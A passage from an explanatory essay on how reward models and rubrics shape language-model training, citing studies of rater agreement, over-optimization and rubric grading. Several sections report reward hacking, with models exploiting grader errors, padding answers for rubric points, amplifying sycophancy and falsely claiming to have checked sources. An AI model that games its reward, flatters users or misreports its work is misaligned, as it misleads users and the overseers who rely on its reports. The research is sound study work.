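To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. A pair that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

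These tests mostly used one-word answers, so they don't show how much a finished chatbot's full answers would differ. They do show that raters aren't the only possible source of unlisted attributes. When the comparisons contain little information about an attribute, the pretrained model may largely determine its weight. This could fill a gap in the ratings if, for example, the pretrained model already associates exposing an address with bad answers. It could also add a preference that no rater holds, and two companies that bought identical ratings but used different pretrained models could end up with models that have different values.

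### How often scores depart from raters' choices

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a reward model reproduces the choices it learns from by comparing an open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. The model scored the answer that raters chose higher in 57% of pairs before training and in 74% after. In the other 26%, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher. These included 8% of all pairs, in which the model had scored the chosen answer higher before training.

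Some of these departures are unavoidable. If raters pick the more popular answer 75% of the time, a reward model that always scores the popular answer higher contradicts the other 25% of their choices. The reward models in Buyl and colleagues' study contradicted a similar share.

Many of the pairs were also nearly impossible to tell apart. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, it found no difference in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its labels matched the raters' choices in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the raters, but in only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them. The reward model may have corrected raters' mistakes in some of those disagreements, though two language models can also share a bias.

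The study also has encouraging evidence for the coverage argument. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each answer for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed the score. After training on Anthropic's data, the reward model penalized privacy violations more heavily, although Anthropic had mostly let raters decide what counted as harm. People trying to provoke a chatbot may often ask for private information, so privacy was probably not a rare attribute in this data.

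Irrelevant features can also affect the reward model's scores. The researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The reward model has only 435 million parameters, so irrelevant features may affect larger ones less.

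### What happens when training searches for high scores

Even a reward model that works well on ordinary answers can fail on unusual ones, and training looks for unusual answers if they score highly. With the usual penalty on drift, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(strength × score)

where "strength" is higher when the penalty is weaker. Small differences in score therefore become large differences in behavior as the strength increases.

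*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a model that gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% some spurious feature. If only the bad answer has that feature, at a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula then gives these results:

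| Strength of optimization | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization improves the model, but strong optimization makes it worse than it was at the start. The reward model would have looked sound in testing because it ranks the two common answers correctly. The bad answer might, for example, seem thorough because it includes a stranger's address. Raters comparing random pairs would see it in only about 4% of comparisons.

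*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. Its theory assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At an optimization strength of 10, about 63% of the trained model's answers then come from the top-scoring tenth of the original model's answers. Errors in scoring that tenth therefore matter far more than errors in scoring mediocre answers, which the trained model seldom gives.

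Their experiments used AI-written rubrics as the reward, with GPT-4.1 standing in for human judgment. The initial rubrics picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 66% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40% of pairs of stronger ones. The researchers counted ties as errors, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. When they trained models on these rubrics for a long time, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly, both in GPT-4.1's judgment and on separate medical and financial tests. Rubrics that were better at telling strong answers apart delayed the decline.

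Other recent experiments show what models learn to exploit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model and tested it on 320 new examples. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33% in the first 45 of 476 training steps, even though the model had not drifted far from its starting point by the standard measure, which stayed below 0.01.

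*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Those scores reinforced the chat model's apologies, and it kept apologizing until training collapsed.

This outcome isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward can be wrong without doing harm. If every score is too high by the same amount, for example, the answers are still ranked correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favor particular kinds of answers.

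### When optimization strengthens a bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed had a higher average score than the ones that corrected the mistake.

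They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored better, and more truthful on the others. Optimization can therefore strengthen a good value that raters expressed as well as a bad one.

However, the average score doesn't always predict whether optimization will make a behavior more or less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a few sycophantic answers score extremely high, strong optimization can increase sycophancy even when sycophantic answers score lower on average. The small weight that one privacy-minded rater in 20 could add to a reward model is also an average over the answers raters saw, so optimization could still favor a rare answer that exposes an address but scores very highly on everything else.

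The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when raters judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's raters did, because raters may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs.

### Attributes that raters can't see

Teams can limit over-optimization by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's answers and updating the reward model. This should help with faults that are rare at first but easy to see. Once the model starts exposing addresses in many of its answers, raters will see the problem often, and those who care about privacy can penalize it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated updates slow over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

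New comparisons don't help if raters can't detect the fault. An assistant might claim to have checked a source when it hasn't, or give financial advice that fails years later. If the faulty answer looks as good as the better one, raters will split evenly between them, and adding more raters would only make the estimate of that split more precise.

The problem is worse when the fault makes an answer more appealing. A false claim to have checked a source sounds reassuring, so raters may prefer it, and optimization will then produce more such claims. The survey describes optimization as pushing models toward behavior that the evaluator can't detect. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an attribute that raters can't see counts as omitted, even if the instructions invite them to consider everything. To reward honest checking, raters would need a record of what the assistant did.

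## Whether detailed rubrics do better

Detailed instructions can greatly raise agreement among raters. Röttger and colleagues showed this by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20 and having them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, under different instructions. The first group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

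| Instructions | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two kappas are low because roughly four fifths of the labels had the same value, so two people would agree about 67% of the time by chance.

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more often than people giving their own views, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. A company that defines "helpful" in one sentence may therefore leave its raters about as much discretion as one that asks for their opinion. But labeling a short post is simpler than comparing two long answers, so detailed guidelines might raise agreement less for chat models.

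*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, tested a change closer to chat training. When crowdworkers comparing answers from the same model gave one overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. The researchers also checked a tenth of the ratings and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

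When raters judge helpfulness and harm in separate questions, they don't have to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, but someone still does. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a more helpful answer is also more dangerous. Dai and colleagues settled that tradeoff during training by maximizing helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit they set.

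Breaking a judgment into smaller parts doesn't always help. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers that doctors and two AI models had written to patients' questions. The physicians rated either a whole answer or individual sentences from it, using a detailed codebook in both cases.

| Quality | Kappa for whole answers | Kappa for sentences |
|---|---|---|
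| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Warns of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings. A physician can check a factual claim by reading one sentence, but judging relevance or noticing a missing warning requires reading the whole answer. Warmth in a condolence letter is probably more like relevance than correctness, so rating the letter sentence by sentence might make raters less consistent about warmth.

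### When raters agree on the wrong rule

Kappa measures how consistently people apply a label (reliability), not whether the label captures the quality it is supposed to capture (validity). Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that detailed guidelines improve reliability, but not whether the guidelines define hate speech well. Raters would agree even more under a rule that every post with an exclamation mark is hateful, though that rule wouldn't identify hate speech.

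In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when several teams try to raise agreement on the same task. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-sentence definitions and scored chatbot replies for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair discussed its disagreements, settled hard cases and wrote guidelines. The title compares these rulings to common law, in which judges build rules from precedents that differ between countries.

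The two pairs that kept rescoring the same replies after each discussion reached their target kappa of 0.7, but their guidelines became less alike. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other counted its sentences and checked its facts. Among the remaining pairs, two judged humanlikeness without considering the earlier conversation, so a reply that just repeated the user's words could score well. Two others marked such replies down.

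The researchers then had crowdworkers apply all six sets of guidelines. For the four sets written by the remaining pairs, crowdworkers using the same guidelines had an average kappa of 0.31 on information content, compared with 0.22 for crowdworkers using different ones. The set whose users agreed most with each other (0.54) was also the set whose users agreed least with users of the other three (0.17 on average). A company that chose among the four by kappa would have picked the most idiosyncratic set. No independent measure of information content was available, so those guidelines may still have been right, but their high kappa isn't evidence of it.

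Two people can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of labeling 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, with two annotators using each. One pair chose the labels directly, and reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for hard cases. The other pair never saw the labels. They named which of 12 guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their answers into labels. This pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but in 66 of those cases both choices led to the same label, so an ordinary dataset, which records only the labels, would have counted them as agreement.

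### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the rubric-based training that researchers described in 2025 and 2026, an AI grader usually replaces the human rater. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI introduced the standard version in *Rubrics as Rewards* to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions whose answers a program can't simply check.

They had a strong language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The model also marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then decided whether each new answer met each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

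reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. A rubric might have one essential criterion (telling the parent to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old), two important ones (how to take a temperature and which warning signs to watch for), and two optional ones (fluids and light clothing). The weights add up to 3.0. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 1.0/3.0, or 0.33, while an answer that covers everything except the urgent advice scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.

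During training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. No person compares the answers. Human judgment enters through the reference answers, the weights and whatever the AI models learned from people earlier.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version without a fixed sum. The grader reads the answer and the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself, and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

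Some projects combine rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination got better results than either method alone.

### What rubrics improve

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of the prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

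| What the AI grader saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In each row, the grader gave a single overall score. Rubrics helped whether or not a reference answer was available, and AI-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise," did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, so detail about the particular question evidently mattered more than having a list.

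HealthBench is a favorable test for this method because it also uses rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes in training could have scored higher on the test by doing the same. The relative gain over direct scoring was up to 31% on HealthBench, but only up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't depend on a rubric.

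These comparisons also don't show that rubrics beat people's open preferences, because they compared rubrics with direct scores from an AI grader. A closer comparison favors open preferences. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on either rubric scores or scores from an existing reward model that had learned from overall preferences. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, an AI-graded set of difficult chat requests. The original model scored 61.8. Late in training, the rubric version averaged 67.4 and the preference version averaged 77.1.

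Arena-Hard scores are based on which of two answers is better overall, so the benchmark presumably favors training with a preference reward, just as HealthBench favors training with rubrics. The result also comes from one small model, and the reward model's training data wasn't limited to data from people working from open instructions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a detailed rubric is always the better training signal.

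### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can earn more rubric points by exploiting the grader or by exploiting the rubric. To separate the two, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) and had three frontier models regrade the answers (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

With the weak grader, much of the improvement was false. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how much of the newly awarded credit all three frontier models rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Typical mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, inferring a claim the answer never made, and accepting a mention of the general topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly reports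 that a grader may still award credit after researchers delete the passage that earned it.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger grader. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

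The rubrics may help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalizing unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could become misleading or bloated. The evidence is correlational, however, because the researchers didn't change the balance of the criteria and retrain.

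*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline and traced part of it to adding the criteria scores together. After rubric training, a medical model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response made the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the separate criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

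The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording an answer. A model can therefore make up for omitting the main recommendation by adding easy items, as in the invented fever rubric.

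To prevent this, the researchers sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This change alone recovered about a third of the loss, while cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it. Requiring all the criteria at once would be too strict (both answers in the fever example would score 0), so the full method uses two to five groups. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. The full method reached 36.8 on the separate criteria, still well below the untrained model's score.

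Training with a rubric can also weaken a quality that the rubric lists. In Xia and colleagues' rubric training, scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily as the total score rose, and the answers grew 38% longer between steps 400 and 600. Each criterion's weight stays the same however badly an answer neglects it, so a small weight may protect a quality no better than the flat reward protected privacy in the earlier budget example.

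Researchers have proposed many remedies for rubric gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model can't learn to satisfy a fixed list. In tests by Xia and colleagues, dropping half the criteria raised the average Arena-Hard score late in training from 67.4 to 69.5. Their own method, which compares answers separately on each broad quality, raised it to 72.5. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. But dropping or rebalancing criteria can't protect an attribute that isn't in the rubric.

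Most of the failures come from medicine, and rubric training does better elsewhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model for writing and usually did for dialogue. For science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%. An AI judge without a rubric is therefore not a neutral measure of quality either, and none of these studies asked human readers which answers were better.

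### What a vague criterion leaves to the grader

A rubric limits discretion only if its criteria are specific. An AI grader has little to decide when the item is "mentions a fever above 38°C", but for "gives appropriately concise advice" it must decide what length is appropriate. It then uses its own judgment on that item, where human raters would have used theirs on the whole answer.

AI graders agree less often on criteria that require more judgment. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to reports from three research assistants. The two graders disagreed 27.9% of the time on criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% on criteria about listing items or covering a topic in depth. Their overall kappa was 0.53. A team could improve agreement by removing the criteria about analysis, but the rubric would then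 measure less of what makes a research report good.

Giving a grader separate criteria also doesn't guarantee separate judgments. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) had AI graders score simplified German sentences for simplicity, preserved meaning and fluency. They found the original definitions too vague for the AI graders, so they had GPT-4o rewrite them with help from human experts. Even with the new definitions, the AI graders' scores for simplicity and preserved meaning had a correlation of 0.82 (1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly), compared with 0.25 for human experts. The human experts often saw that a sentence had become simpler by losing some of its meaning, while the AI graders seem to have given each sentence something close to one overall score for all three qualities.

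Rao and Callison-Burch try to prevent this by having the grader judge each criterion in a separate request. The grader can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, an option Lambert's raters didn't have within the comparison scale. Worked examples help a little, with five of them raising a grader's accuracy on students' chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, measured against human grading. Shared blind spots may be harder to fix. In a test with invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70% of the answers labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long. Training with such a grader could easily make answers longer even if the rubric included brevity as a criterion.

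### What each approach costs and reveals

| | Raters with open instructions | Raters with detailed instructions | AI grader with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little preparation, but raters must judge every comparison | Writing and training take time, and judging may be slower | Each grade is cheap, but most prompts need their own criteria |
| Consistency | Often low | Can be high where the rules are clear | High on simple items, with repeated errors |
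| Visible values | Only the choices | The rules, if published, but seldom the reasons | The criteria and weights, but not how the grader interprets them |
| Omitted attributes | Can enter if raters notice them | Enter through gaps or catch-all questions | Earn nothing under a fixed sum |

Extra detail can slow human raters down. Bologna and colleagues' physicians took an average of 239 seconds to judge a whole answer and 460 seconds to judge it sentence by sentence. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about half the time. Ruggeri and colleagues' annotators took about 60 minutes to label 100 sentences and about 150 minutes when they had to identify the guideline. AI graders avoid most of these delays, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that the stronger grader cost much more to run than the weak one, which is partly why weak graders remain common.

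The clearest advantage of rubrics is that people can inspect them. Mahmoud and colleagues could classify nearly 13,000 criteria and find that most of the weight went to criteria that rewarded additions. Nobody can inspect open comparisons in this way, because each one records only a choice. A critic who reads a rubric can, for example, notice that it has no item about privacy and ask for one.

The advantage is smaller when a grader combines the criteria itself, since the weights are then hidden again. Yet Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that having the grader score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the unchanged criteria did. A grader that judges the answer as a whole can presumably avoid letting a reminder about fluids make up for missing an emergency. Some discretion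 seems useful even with a detailed rubric.

### Combining rubrics with open judgments

A simple hybrid keeps the separate criteria and adds an open question about overall quality, much as NVIDIA's manual does with its catch-all. The two scores are difficult to combine, because if the open score mostly repeats the rubric score, adding it rewards the same qualities twice.

Xia and colleagues address this by using only the part of the preference score that the rubric doesn't predict:

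leftover preference = preference score − the part predicted by the rubric scores

Suppose two answers meet the same rubric criteria, but one reveals a stranger's address. The rubric scores them equally. If the preference model scores the answer without the address higher, that leftover difference in preference can influence training, even though no criterion mentions privacy.

On Arena-Hard, this hybrid averaged 79.6 late in training, compared with 78.1 for simply adding the two rewards, 77.1 for the preference reward alone and 67.4 for the rubric alone. The hybrid therefore beat the rubric alone by 12.2 points, but the preference reward alone by only 2.5. Xia and colleagues tested the hybrid only on chat, because they had no suitable preference models for medicine or science, where rubric training has failed most clearly.

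The leftover can contain a taste for flattery, headings or particular words as well as neglected values, because the rubric doesn't predict any of these. It can't contain an attribute the preference model never learned. A designer could inspect the answers with the largest leftovers to see what the rubric is missing, then decide which of those qualities to reward.

In another hybrid, raters choose an answer under open instructions and briefly explain why, and designers turn recurring or important explanations into rubric items. This could be especially useful for attributes that usually come up too rarely for a reward model to learn them from choices alone. For example, one rater's note that "this gives out somebody's home address" could be enough to alert a designer.

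Designers could then add the problem as a failure clause, so that a model couldn't make up for exposing an address by including more facts. They would still have to read the notes and reject any requests for flattery. Methods that infer criteria from choices alone, such as Inverse Constitutional AI, are cheaper, but they tend to drop reasons that apply to few comparisons.

Asking raters to explain their choices takes time and can push them toward answers that are easy to defend, and the explanations they give may not be their real reasons. A project could limit these problems by asking for explanations on only a sample of comparisons. It would also need to keep collecting them, because a model trained on the revised rubric may develop faults that earlier raters never saw. Existing research contains parts of this design, but a fair test would compare it with open instructions and a fixed rubric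 on the same prompts. People who had seen neither the criteria nor the training scores would judge the final answers.
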